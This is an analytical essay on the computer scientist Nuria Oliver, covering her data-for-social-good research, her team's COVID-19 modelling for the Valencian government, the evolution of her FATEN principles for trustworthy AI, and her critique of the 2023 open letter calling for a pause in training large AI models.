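# Nuria Oliver's case for human-centric and trustworthy AI

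## Data for the public good: the origins of Oliver's case, 2016 to 2022

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist who works on computational models of human behaviour and on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). According to *How Valencia crushed Covid with AI*, a WIRED article by Marx (2021), she took her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, with a thesis on algorithms that recognise and predict human interactions from video and other sensor data. She then spent more than seven years at Microsoft. Her official biography, ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver*, lists her later posts as scientific director at the telecoms company Telefónica and director of data science research at Vodafone. In 2020 she co-founded ELLIS Alicante, a non-profit research foundation in her home town, which she still directs. It belongs to the European Laboratory for Learning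 and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI research centres that she also helped to found. According to ELLIS's *Discover the Sites* (2025), the foundation studies AI that models people, AI that interacts with them and AI that they can trust. The Valencian regional government provided funding to set it up.

The foundation is also called the Institute for Human(ity)-Centric AI. Human-centric AI is AI intended to serve and complement people, and it should be judged by its effect on their lives and rights. The term is popular but loosely defined. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, counts more than 1,600 academic texts and 27 universities with laboratories under the "human-centred" label, and disputes several of its assumptions, including that blending humans with AI is desirable.

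Trustworthy AI is a narrower, official term. The European Commission appointed an expert group in 2018, and the group's ethics guidelines of 2019 define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
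- accountability

The risk-focused safety agenda covers research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including a loss of human control over it. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models brought this agenda to wide public attention. The agenda overlaps with the European list, which also includes safety and human oversight, but it gives priority to preventing the worst outcomes. Oliver came to these debates through a different issue, the use of personal data by governments and companies.

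### "The Tyranny of Data?"

*The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016), a book chapter with Oliver as its fifth author, examines "social good algorithms", which strongly influence decisions about public goods such as health, safety, access to finance and fair employment. The case for them is that human officials have often allocated resources in biased, corrupt or inefficient ways, and data seem to offer something more objective.

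The promise is clearest in public health, where phone records help to predict where a disease will spread. They show movement continuously, while a household survey gives only a snapshot of where people travel, and respondents misremember. In countries with poor statistics, researchers have used phone data and satellite images to map poverty. Lenders can use similar data to assess people who have no credit history. In policing, more than 50 American cities had adopted PredPol, a program that marks squares of 500 by 500 feet where crime is most likely. The police in Santa Cruz, California, reported a dramatic fall in burglaries after they adopted such forecasts, but a before-and-after comparison reported by a product's user is weak evidence that the product worked. Oliver had co-written studies on predicting crime hotspots and scoring credit from phone data, so some of the warnings that follow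 come from someone who had built such systems.

Lepri and colleagues begin with two privacy problems. The first is that algorithms can infer facts that a person never disclosed. One study predicted men's sexual orientation and users' religion and politics, largely from Facebook "Likes". The second is that removing names does not make people anonymous. In a phone database of 1.5 million people, four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

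The chapter follows the sociologist Jenna Burrell in tracing opacity, the next danger, to three causes. Owners hide algorithms to protect their intellectual property, most citizens lack the skills to understand them, and some models, deep neural networks above all, are hard for anyone to interpret. Law can force disclosure, while education and independent experts can help the people affected. The main answer to models that resist interpretation is to use simpler ones. This is the chapter's most demanding position, because it requires a public body to accept somewhat less accurate predictions so that it can give reasons for its decisions.

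Discrimination can arise in several ways. A model may give too much weight to a proxy such as a postcode, or an agency may use a model in a setting it does not fit. Biased records may be used both to train a system and to show that it works. People can also be penalized for what others did. Some credit card companies cut a customer's limit because other shoppers at the same stores had repaid badly.

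The word "tyranny" comes from the economist William Easterly, whose book *The Tyranny of Experts* attacks development projects that treat poverty as a technical problem and ignore the rights of the poor. His example is the Mubende district of Uganda, where soldiers drove farmers from their homes so that a British company could plant trees, under a World Bank project meant to raise local incomes. In the cycle Easterly describes, experts present an intervention as objective, the intended beneficiaries cannot see how the decision was made, and nobody answers for the damage. Lepri and colleagues fear that governments will replace the experts with data and keep the rest of this cycle. They therefore object to top-down government by data, a problem that better accuracy alone would not solve.

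They set three requirements. First, people should own and control their personal data, for instance in secure personal stores, and give explicit consent to its use. Analysis of aggregated data must preserve privacy. Second, algorithms should be transparent and the people who use them accountable. One model for this is the Open Algorithms project, which sends approved code to run on a company's own servers so that only the results leave them. Third, governments should test policies in "living labs", communities of volunteers who try out new services in everyday life. The Mobile Territorial Lab in Italy followed more than 100 families for over three years through phones and questionnaires, and let them share their spending habits with one another through a personal data store.

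The chapter's findings on privacy and discrimination have better support than its remedies, because published studies back the findings, while most of the remedies were prototypes in 2016. Personal control of data also addresses only part of the problem, since it would have done little for the credit card customer whose limit fell because of other people's records. The chapter calls its demands "human-centric", a term that *Ethical Machines* (Lepri, Oliver and Pentland, 2021) later applied to AI as a whole. Oliver later condensed her own list of demands into the acronym FATEN.

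### COVID-19 in the Valencian region

During the pandemic, Oliver was able to try data-driven policy inside a government. In mid-March 2020 she contacted officials of the Generalitat Valenciana, the government of a region of about five million people, and it appointed her honorary commissioner for AI and data science. She led a team of more than 20 scientists until April 2022. XPRIZE's *VALENCIA IA4COVID* describes the work as largely a volunteer effort.

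Oliver (2022) reports in *Data Science for Social Good* that the team first used mobility data from Spain's three largest phone operators, which the National Statistics Institute supplied as counts of people moving between areas. Between 16 March and 27 April 2020, an average of 88 per cent of the region's population stayed in their home area on working days, and 92 per cent at weekends and on holidays. The team also grouped areas that exchanged many travellers into clusters. It found 27 clusters in a normal week of November 2019 and between 50 and 60 during the lockdown, a sign that the region had broken up into small, separate pockets. Because some clusters crossed regional borders, Oliver concluded that neighbouring regions should coordinate their restrictions.

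Another model simulated the region's inhabitants as individuals. In its simulations, even contact tracing that was 40 per cent effective reduced cases considerably. Other models forecast hospital admissions and the share of intensive care beds in use, five to seven days ahead, for each of 24 health departments. Oliver calls the intensive care forecasts "competitive" and writes that health departments used them daily, but gives no error figure for them.

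The best-measured model is the one the team entered in the Pandemic Response Challenge, a contest run by the XPRIZE foundation. Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, explain how it works. The quantity to predict, R, is the day-to-day ratio of new cases (averaged over a week), adjusted for the share of people still open to infection. One neural network, h, estimates R from its course over the previous 21 days. A second, g, reads the restrictions in force over the same period, such as school closures. The forecast combines them:

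R(n) = (1 − g(restrictions up to day n−1)) × h(R up to day n−1)

Stricter measures raise g, which lowers the forecast. Across 236 countries and regions, the average error over three weeks was 126 cases per 100,000 inhabitants, about 20 per cent lower than the 158 for the organisers' baseline model. Over 180 days it was 804, about 14 per cent lower than the baseline's 935. The team's average rank in this phase was third among all entrants.

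In the second phase, teams had to build a "prescriptor", a program that recommends up to ten plans with the best balance between the cost of restrictions and the number of cases. One plan beats another if it costs no more and leads to fewer infections. In simulation, the plans from Oliver's team usually beat those of a simpler method. No government had carried them out, and Lozano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the recommendations against real outcomes. The team won first place and $250,000, according to MIT Media Lab's *Alum Nuria Oliver co-leads XPRIZE-winning team*.

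The remaining source was a survey of the public. In *Assessing the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Spain*, Oliver, Barber and colleagues (2020) analysed 141,865 usable answers from six days around the end of March 2020. Almost 28 per cent of respondents lacked the means to isolate properly at home. People without enough money for food had more than twice the odds of saying they could bear at most another week of confinement. Phone records would not have revealed either fact. The team also used later answers to give practical advice, such as offering multigenerational households somewhere else to isolate.

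The team also used the survey to estimate how many people in Spain had the virus. From respondents who had taken a test, it learned which symptoms and household contacts were associated with a positive result, then applied the pattern to everyone else and arrived at 5.0 per cent. A national antibody study a month later also found 5.0 per cent, and Oliver presents the two as closely aligned. The match is weaker than it looks, because antibody tests detect past infections as well as current ones. Oliver and colleagues estimate that only 45 to 47 per cent of the people the antibody study detected had an active infection during the survey, which means the survey should have found about 2.3 per cent. A version of the model that used symptoms alone gave 3.0 per cent, and Oliver and colleagues suggest that the fuller model also counted household members who fell ill later. The regional estimates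 also differed, with 8.8 per cent in Madrid against 11.3 in the antibody study, and 3.2 in Murcia against 1.4. Respondents chose to take part, and 72 per cent lived in the Valencian region, a skew that reweighting can only partly correct. Still, the estimate came within days, cost very little, and was much more accurate than the 15 per cent that Imperial College London had estimated on 30 March.

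### How far the data changed decisions

The evidence that the work influenced policy comes mostly from people who took part. Oliver writes that it had direct impact on policy. Ana Berenguer, who ran policy analysis in the regional president's cabinet, told Marx that survey results showed ministers how behaviour was changing and that epidemiologists were at first "extremely skeptical". She said that in December 2020 a health official asked for the team's data to support a request to close restaurants, and that a judge approved the closures and a curfew after seeing the data. This is the most specific case on record of the data bearing on a decision, though it does not establish that the judge would have refused without them.

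The model's forecast for the third wave, in January 2021, is better documented. Marx reports that it predicted the exact day on which infections would start to fall and came within one percentage point of the total number of cases. Hospitals could use the forecast to prepare beds.

It is unclear whether the team's advice reduced deaths in the region, and the headline about Valencia having "crushed" the virus goes well beyond the evidence. In the first week of April 2020, people in Madrid were dying at four times the Valencian rate, but most of those who died that week had caught the virus before the team had results to offer. By early November, the region had the fewest accumulated infections per head in Spain. Daily infections then rose from 1,450 in late December to more than 8,000 a month later, daily deaths rose sixfold, and the region's infection rate became one of the highest in Europe.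 These figures don't measure the team's effect, because nobody compared the region with a similar one that lacked such advice. The regional government also partly funded the work it was using, so an outside evaluation would have been more useful than the usual endorsements.

Bolt, Gil-González and Oliver (2024) report in *Unconventional data, unprecedented insights* that participants in their study valued unconventional data as a complement to traditional health data and thought the public sector had made too little use of them.

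The Valencian work met the 2016 requirements unevenly and did best on privacy. The team received the phone data as totals, without the individual trails that make people easy to identify. Relying on the statistics institute's own description, Oliver states that the project met the anonymisation conditions of EU data protection law. The survey was anonymous, and every question was optional except the one asking for explicit consent. Before publishing the answers, the team removed postcodes and times.

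The record on transparency is mixed. The statistics institute later made its mobility data public, and the team published the design of its model. But the predictor was a set of deep neural networks, the kind of model that the 2016 chapter advised against where decisions affect individuals or groups, and its forecasts informed restrictions on a whole region. Officials and a judge still made the final decisions, and Francisco Escolano, a member of the team, told Marx that politicians must decide which social and economic harms are acceptable.

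Large numbers of citizens took part by answering survey questions chosen by the team and the government, whereas volunteers in a living lab try out a policy and help to shape it. The survey's research protocol was submitted for approval to the cabinet of the regional president, which would also use the results.

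## The FATEN principles and how they changed, 2019 to 2025

Oliver had drawn up her FATEN list before the pandemic. In "Governance in the Era of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms", her chapter in the essay collection *Women Shaping Global Economic Governance*, she credits the acronym to a text she had published a year earlier with Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering (Oliver, 2019). She uses it there to sum up principles that other people had proposed. She gave a slightly different version on 6 September 2019, when she opened the academic year for Catalonia's universities with the lecture *Hacia una inteligencia artificial por y para la sociedad* ("Towards an artificial intelligence by and for society") (Oliver, 2019).

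Three later texts set out the list again. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Oliver's July 2022 chapter for a European Commission report, gives the fullest account of how to enforce the principles. A year later, Barcelona City Council's magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis* published a shorter article, *Ethical, responsible artificial intelligence for the common good* (2023). The latest version is in *Inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales*, which Oliver wrote for the magazine of Telefónica's foundation in November 2025.

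From 2022 Oliver also describes FATEN as an extension of the four basic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Three of them keep their names in her list, and justice becomes fairness, which her Spanish texts translate as *justicia*. The T is the main addition. Others had already made a similar addition. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, describe an emerging agreement on five principles for AI, the four from medicine plus "explicability", which covers explanation and accountability. FATEN's five letters match these closely, so it is distinctive mostly for the further values that Oliver attached to the letters.

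### What the letters stand for

F is for fairness, by which Oliver means that a system should not discriminate. In her 2022 chapter, she attributes discrimination to biased readings of the results, as well as to the biased data and ill-suited models described in the 2016 chapter. One of her examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and informs criminal sentencing in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that it was more likely to flag black defendants than white ones, although its overall accuracy was similar for both groups. In 2019 Oliver said that lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists urgently needed to develop and test different measures of fairness for different tasks.

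A is for autonomy, accountability and augmentation. Autonomy means that people choose their own thoughts and actions. Oliver worries that companies can now model a person's tastes, needs and weaknesses well enough to influence them without their noticing. In 2022 she wrote that such models "could be – and probably are" used in this way, but in both the lecture and the 2025 article she treats elections in the United States and Britain as clear evidence that they are. Neither cites a study that measured any effect on voters.

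Accountability means making clear who is responsible for the consequences of an algorithm's decision, as with other products. Augmentation means that AI should support human judgement rather than replace people. Oliver's example is a program that detects tumours in X-rays better than a person can, while doctors still make the diagnosis and choose the treatment.

T is for trust and transparency. According to Oliver, trust requires competence (the ability to carry out a task), reliability (competence sustained over time), honesty and transparency. Trust is also specific to a purpose, since we may trust someone with our money but not with our children.

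Oliver considers a system transparent only if a person without expertise can observe it and understand it easily. No large language model meets this standard, which requires far more than the documentation that the EU Code of Practice later requested from AI companies. She gives the same three causes of opacity as the 2016 chapter: secrecy, users' lack of knowledge and complexity. In 2019 she suggested the "right to an explanation" in EU data protection law as a remedy for secrecy, but warned that powerful commercial and government interests could stand in the way. She also wants people to know whether they are talking to a machine.

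E covers beneficence, equity and, in most versions, education. Beneficence means getting the greatest benefit from AI, subject to three conditions:

- Sustainability, because training and running large models takes a great deal of energy.
- Diversity, both in the teams that build AI and in what recommendation systems show people. Oliver noted in 2019 that women held fewer than 20 per cent of technical posts in most technology companies.
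- Veracity, because AI can produce text, sound and images that people cannot tell from genuine ones.

This rests on a distinction between technological development and progress. In the lecture, Oliver defined progress as having to improve the lives of people and other living things, and the state of the planet.

Equity is the most political part of FATEN. Oliver argues that land was the main source of wealth for thousands of years, and that factories and machines replaced it after the Industrial Revolution. Today the main source may be data and the ability to use them, and a few American and Chinese companies hold a large share. In the lecture she said that three of the world's five most populous "countries" were Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, all run by one unelected president. She also said that Google handled more than 90 per cent of internet searches in the United States and Amazon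 half of online shopping. The 2025 article repeats these figures, along with a combined market value of more than five trillion euros for the technology giants. That total was badly out of date by then, and the growth since 2019 strengthens her point about concentration.

Her remedy is new models for owning, managing and regulating data. She has become more cautious about ownership since the 2016 chapter, in which she wanted people to own their personal data. In the lecture, and again in 2025, she concedes that "ownership" is hard to define for something intangible that anyone can copy endlessly at almost no cost.

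N is for non-maleficence, or minimising harm. It includes prudence, which in the 2019 chapter means weighing several options at the start of a design and ensuring that good data and qualified experts are available. Systems should also be reliable, secure against attack and reproducible, where reproducible means that the same input leads to the same behaviour. Reproducibility suits a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot, which normally generates its text partly at random.

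Oliver also places privacy under N and defines it unusually broadly. She argues that a system should not infer or use facts such as religion or sexual orientation unless the person decides otherwise. In 2019 she also suggested new rights, including a right to meaningful human contact where chatbots run a service and a right not to be profiled or subliminally influenced by algorithms.

### How the list changed

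Fairness, autonomy, accountability, augmentation, transparency, beneficence and non-maleficence are in all five versions. The differences concern the following items.

| Item | Chapter, 2019 | Lecture, September 2019 | Chapter, July 2022 | Article, July 2023 | Article, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (under F) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trust | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
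| Three causes of opacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Education | Yes | Yes | In a diagram only | No | Yes |
| Equality or equity | No | Equality | Both words | Equity | Equity |
| Robustness (under N) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Link to medical ethics | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the list was therefore in place by September 2019. The lecture includes trust and equality, which the chapter of the same year lacks. It drops cooperation, the chapter's call for companies, governments and civil society to share resources and knowledge. The change from "equality" to "equity" seems to be only in wording, because the argument under that heading about data and market power stayed the same.

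Education returned to the principles in 2025, though it can look new to someone who compares only the two most recent articles. The 2019 chapter proposed teaching computational thinking as a core subject from primary school, and training politicians, citizens and workers whose jobs AI would change. Oliver kept the idea in between, moving it to her recommendations in 2022, and the Barcelona City Council article ends with an appeal to educate and to learn.

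In 2025, Oliver gives a new reason for urgency. Students can now produce an essay on almost any subject in seconds, whether or not its content is true. She thinks this calls traditional teaching and assessment into question and makes critical thinking more important. Elsewhere in the article, she says that people who leave too many decisions to AI risk losing skills such as writing and empathy.

Robustness, by contrast, is named in the 2023 article but not in the 2025 entry for N. The 2023 article says it is imperative to verify the safety of models, particularly deep neural networks, and to evaluate them thoroughly before they are used in the real world. This is the closest FATEN comes to the vocabulary of the risk-focused safety agenda. The 2025 entry returns to the shorter wording of the 2019 lecture, much of which the article reuses. The 2025 article also calls for independent audits,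 so the shorter wording should not be read as a change of mind. It suggests that Oliver treats FATEN as a memory aid she adapts to the occasion rather than as an exact specification.

### Fairness in a hiring filter

The 2025 article calls for guarantees against discrimination, for example by recruitment software that unintentionally penalises women or minorities. An invented case, with numbers that are not Oliver's, shows why such a guarantee is hard to write.

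A company receives 500 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 200 applicants are qualified for the job, and in group B, 100 are. The company's filter passes 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified who pass (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Unqualified who pass (10%) | 30 | 40 |
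| All who pass | 190 (38%) | 120 (24%) |

The error rates are identical. In both groups the filter wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the qualified and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the unqualified. Yet it selects 38 per cent of group A and only 24 per cent of group B. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then

selection rate = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q

so with these error rates the two groups can have the same selection rate only if they have the same share of qualified applicants.

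If the company equalises selection rates, the two groups will have different error rates, whether it raises group B's rate or lowers group A's. To pass 38 per cent of group B, it must accept 190 people. Only 100 in that group are qualified, so at least 90 of the 400 unqualified applicants will be accepted, which is 22.5 per cent, against 10 per cent in group A. If it instead cuts group A's rate to 24 per cent, there will be 120 places for 200 qualified people, and at least 40 per cent of them will be rejected, against 20 per cent in group B.

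The company cannot tell from the word "fairness" which rate to equalise, because that depends partly on why the groups differ. If "qualified" means having held a similar job, and employers used to refuse such jobs to group B, then equalising error rates perpetuates the old discrimination. But if the test of qualification is sound, equalising selection rates means treating equally qualified people differently. Oliver called in 2019 for different measures for different tasks, which shows that she knew of the problem, but the later versions of FATEN omit this call.

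### The objection to ethical principles

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, regards fairness as an "essentially contested concept", one that people can reasonably understand in conflicting ways. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI. Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that these initiatives could agree because their terms were so abstract, and that disagreement returns as soon as a developer has to turn a principle into a requirement. Each step in that process needs its own justification beyond agreement on the principle.

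Mittelstadt's main argument is about medicine, and it applies directly to a list presented as derived from medical ethics. He argues that the four principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, while a software company's first duty is to its shareholders. Medicine has centuries of professional norms, which the profession revised after disasters such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. It also has tested methods for putting principles into daily practice, including ethics review committees and licensing. Finally, it can hold practitioners legally and professionally accountable. Without these supports, Mittelstadt argues, developers interpret the principles as they see fit.

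Morley and colleagues are more hopeful about principles, which they see as a necessary common framework, but they find the same gap. Principles have no legal force, so a company or a country can switch to a more convenient set. They cite a survey in which 79 per cent of technology workers wanted practical help with ethical questions. They warn that companies without such help may resort to "ethics bluewashing", making themselves look more ethical than they are.

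FATEN's values can conflict with one another. An auditor who wants to know whether the hiring filter disadvantages a religious minority needs to know the applicants' religion, but Oliver wants AI systems to leave such facts alone unless the person agrees. If few applicants agree, the company will struggle to both protect their privacy and check the filter's fairness. Transparency can also conflict with beneficence, because a more transparent system may be less accurate and therefore do less good. The 2016 chapter accepted that loss of accuracy for public decisions. FATEN has no order of priority for such cases, and Mittelstadt notes that no universally accepted one exists.

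### How far enforcement answers it

Oliver agrees that principles are not enough. In 2022 Oliver wrote that organisations must implement them and comply with them in practice, and she listed ways to make this happen:

- audits of a project's purpose, accuracy, reproducibility, veracity and fairness
- data stewards, people inside an organisation who are responsible for the quality and governance of its data
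- external ethics boards, or a chief ethics officer with the power to audit
- open processes, code and systems
- regulation that makes the principles binding

The 2019 chapter suggested that a European authority certify AI systems before they reached the market, similar to the safety rules for toys and medicines. The 2022 chapter called outside oversight bodies "desirable", and the 2023 article called them necessary. By 2025, Oliver was calling for solid regulation and independent audits, and no longer mentioned data stewards or ethics committees.

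This narrowing was sensible because the mechanisms differ greatly in strength. Oliver introduces data stewards as a form of external oversight, but they work for the organisation they oversee. A steward who discovered that the hiring company's records were incomplete would depend on management to act. The same is true of a chief ethics officer. An outside committee is more independent. The principle of fairness doesn't specify which rate to equalise for a particular job, but a committee could decide this and publish its reasons. Its decision would still be advice unless a law or contract made it binding. Oliver gives no example of a steward or committee that stopped or changed a project.

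If the filter's code were open, outsiders could see how it ranks people, but they could not work out its effects without data on the applicants. An auditor with those data could count how many people from each group had passed. Error rates are harder to measure because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The auditor would have to estimate this, perhaps from the same past records that made the filter suspect. Even a perfect audit only measures a system against a standard that someone else has chosen. Oliver's 2019 warning that transparency and audits do not guarantee accountability still holds.

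Regulation is the strongest reply, because a legislature has the authority to choose a standard and can punish those who ignore it. It also addresses Mittelstadt's point about accountability. Mittelstadt says that the principled approach would count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system uses, so his position is closer to the case for regulation than the title of his paper suggests. But a law can be as vague as a principle. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires its makers to look for bias, without saying which rates have to be equal. Regulators, standards bodies and courts will have to decide that case by case.

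Oliver has less to offer on Mittelstadt's other points. She wants ethicists and local organisations to work alongside engineers, which may produce better methods but does not show that a method works. In her 2019 chapter, she expects developers to follow a code of conduct written by their employer. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to practise anywhere, regardless of their employer's view, but nothing in FATEN would give software developers a comparable duty to the people their systems affect.

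## The dispute over existential risk, 2023 to 2026

Like people who fear that AI could end in catastrophe, Oliver supported regulation, but she rejected their best-known appeal, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In the letter, dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model, eight days earlier. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Jose H. Orallo, a professor at the Technical University of Valencia.

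The institute described a race to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It wanted the laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Other AI research could continue. Meanwhile, it wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of powerful systems, watermarks for synthetic content, audits, liability for damage and public funding for safety research.

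Oliver replied in El País on 3 May. In the English version, *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (Oliver, 2023), she agrees that governing AI is "a priority and a necessity". She then makes five objections:

- Nobody can say what "more powerful than GPT-4" means, because OpenAI keeps the model's capabilities secret.
- Six months is too short to build a system of governance.
- Longtermism, a philosophy concerned with the far future, shaped the letter.
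- Its focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, draws attention away from the harm AI already does.
- Companies chose the direction of AI, and society can choose another.

Other academics had already made similar arguments in the Spanish press. A month earlier, Terrasa (2023) had interviewed experts on both sides for the newspaper El Mundo in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*. José Ignacio Latorre, who wrote a book on ethics for machines, wanted faster lawmaking instead of a halt to research. Óscar Cordón, a professor of AI in Granada, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh objected to the letter's long-term narrative, as Oliver would, and asked for independent audits and solid regulation. Ulises Cortés, who leads an AI group at Barcelona's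 supercomputing centre, had signed the letter because he feared that people would soon be unable to tell truth from falsehood, with enormous damage to democracy. Oliver also wanted to put this problem first.

### The threshold and the timetable

Oliver was right that the letter left its threshold undefined. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not say when another system had passed it. But the Future of Life Institute had offered a partial answer before she wrote. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 31 March, proposed using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for a model's power, and pausing runs above some limit. The institute named no figure, but EU legislators later did. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic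 operations normally face extra duties. The measure is crude, since a better-designed model can do more with less computation, but it shows that a workable threshold was possible.

Oliver argued that six months was too short, since the EU had already spent more than two years on the AI Act. She was right about the pace of legislation: the law took effect in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. But the institute had asked for *at least* six months. It wanted laboratories to write safety protocols in that time while work on governance proceeded, and it conceded in its FAQs that governance would take longer.

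Slow lawmaking can also be an argument for a pause. If a law takes three years and a new generation of models takes one, legislators will write rules for systems that companies have already replaced. Slowing the companies down is one way to close that gap, but Oliver does not consider it in her reply. In the end, no leading laboratory paused.

### Longtermism and extinction

Moderate longtermism holds that future people matter morally and that improving the far future is an important aim. Strong longtermism, which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended, gives that aim priority over most others because vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today. Oliver links longtermism with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Effective altruists fund malaria prevention as well as AI safety,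 so they are not indifferent to present poverty.

Oliver describes longtermist progress as trillions of digital "post-humans" living in a vast simulation and colonising space. Some longtermists have imagined futures like this, but others care about ordinary human descendants. She has a better case when she warns that the philosophy can justify neglecting people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explain that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any present concern once it is multiplied by a practically endless line of future generations. They also object that the probabilities are personal judgements about unprecedented events, and that the arithmetic makes them look like measurements. Yet they accept that future people matter, and they take long-term risks seriously.

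Concern about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy lowers the chance of extinction in the next few decades by an amount d. Eight billion people are alive, and 10 trillion more could live later. The expected number of lives saved is

counting only the living: d × 8 billion

counting future people too: d × (8 billion + 10 trillion)

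If d is one in a thousand, the policy saves 8 million living people on average, which would make it urgent under any ethical view. If d is one in a billion, it saves eight living people on average, or about 10,000 people counting future generations, and only a longtermist would still give it high priority. Much of the dispute is therefore about probability. Oliver calls superhuman, uncontrolled AI "hypothetical" but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

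Her claim that longtermists influenced the letter is plausible but proves little, because the questions about control would need an answer even if longtermists had inspired every line. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. It cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard work among longtermists, but also *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models whose authors published a sharp response to the letter. The main text contains nothing about digital people or colonising space, and the word "existential" occurs only in the references and the signatories' affiliations.

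### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Oliver lists nine problems that she says should have come first and calls them "noticeably absent" from the letter. The institute's two texts only partly support that claim.

| Oliver's list | Letter, 22 March 2023 | FAQs, 31 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, consent and intellectual property | No | No |
| Exploitation of workers who label data | No | Only as harm to labour in general |
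| Bias and discrimination | No | Yes |
| Lack of transparency | Yes | In passing |
| Carbon footprint | No | Yes, as environmental damage |
| Subliminal manipulation | Only as propaganda | Only as misleading output |
| False content | Yes | Yes |
| Fragility of models | Yes, as a call for robustness | No |
| Concentration of power | Only as "unelected tech leaders" | Yes |

She was right about four of the nine, and discrimination is a striking omission from a letter about AI's risks to society. The other five appear in the letter at least in part. The institute also raised the automation of jobs, which her list leaves out. In the FAQs it called present harms "deeply concerning" and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act, although far fewer people will have read the FAQs than the letter.

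*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, makes the fullest case that a text can draw attention away from present harms even when it mentions them. Three of the four work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. They argue that making extinction a global priority must take attention and effort from other problems, because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Remedies can also conflict, since limits on the open release of models might help contain a rogue system but would reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

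Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is extremely unlikely, so they give research on extreme risks low priority, though they do not want it to stop. Their reasons are that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that the long transition to a fully automated economy should provide many chances to intervene. They compare the risk to asteroid strikes, a real danger on which governments spend little. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that people would use those chances, because companies racing each other have a reason to ignore warnings.

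In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) arrive at similar priorities for different reasons. They expect reckless or malicious people using AI to become dangerous long before a rogue system does, and they fear that rules proposed by leading companies would entrench those companies' power. They recommend institutions that reduce today's harms and can also respond to new ones. Müller and Spielkamp add that rights violations can erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against a catastrophe. This supports Oliver's priorities better than the complaint about distraction does, because it gives even people who fear extinction a reason to work on present harms.

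The Spanish press offers some evidence on whether the distraction happened. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 texts that six Spanish news outlets, including El País, published between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched for the word "risk" and sorted 547 statements by who or what was in danger. Risks to civilisation and humanity were the largest group, at 27.7 per cent, followed by risks to individuals, such as surveillance and manipulation, at 26.5 per cent. The economy, social groups and institutions made up another 36.9 per cent. Extinction was far from crowding out other risks, especially as the "civilisation" category also included autonomous weapons and disinformation campaigns. But the environment received only five mentions, which supports Oliver on one item of her list.

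The monthly counts show no clear displacement either. Statements about risks to individuals rose from 9 in March to 24 in April, when debate over the letter peaked and statements about risks to civilisation reached 25. In May, statements about individuals fell to 17 while those about civilisation rose to 31, so the two may have competed for space that month. The counts are small, and the search missed any article that described discrimination or surveillance without using the word "risk".

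Oliver's suspicion of motives was also common in these newspapers. Several articles suggested that AI companies encouraged talk of an apocalypse to deter politicians from passing laws that would restrict their business. García-Orosa and colleagues think this is possible, but the passages they quote express suspicion without giving evidence of a plan. One passage reports the view of Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, that companies benefit when people concerned with equity and people concerned with extinction quarrel.

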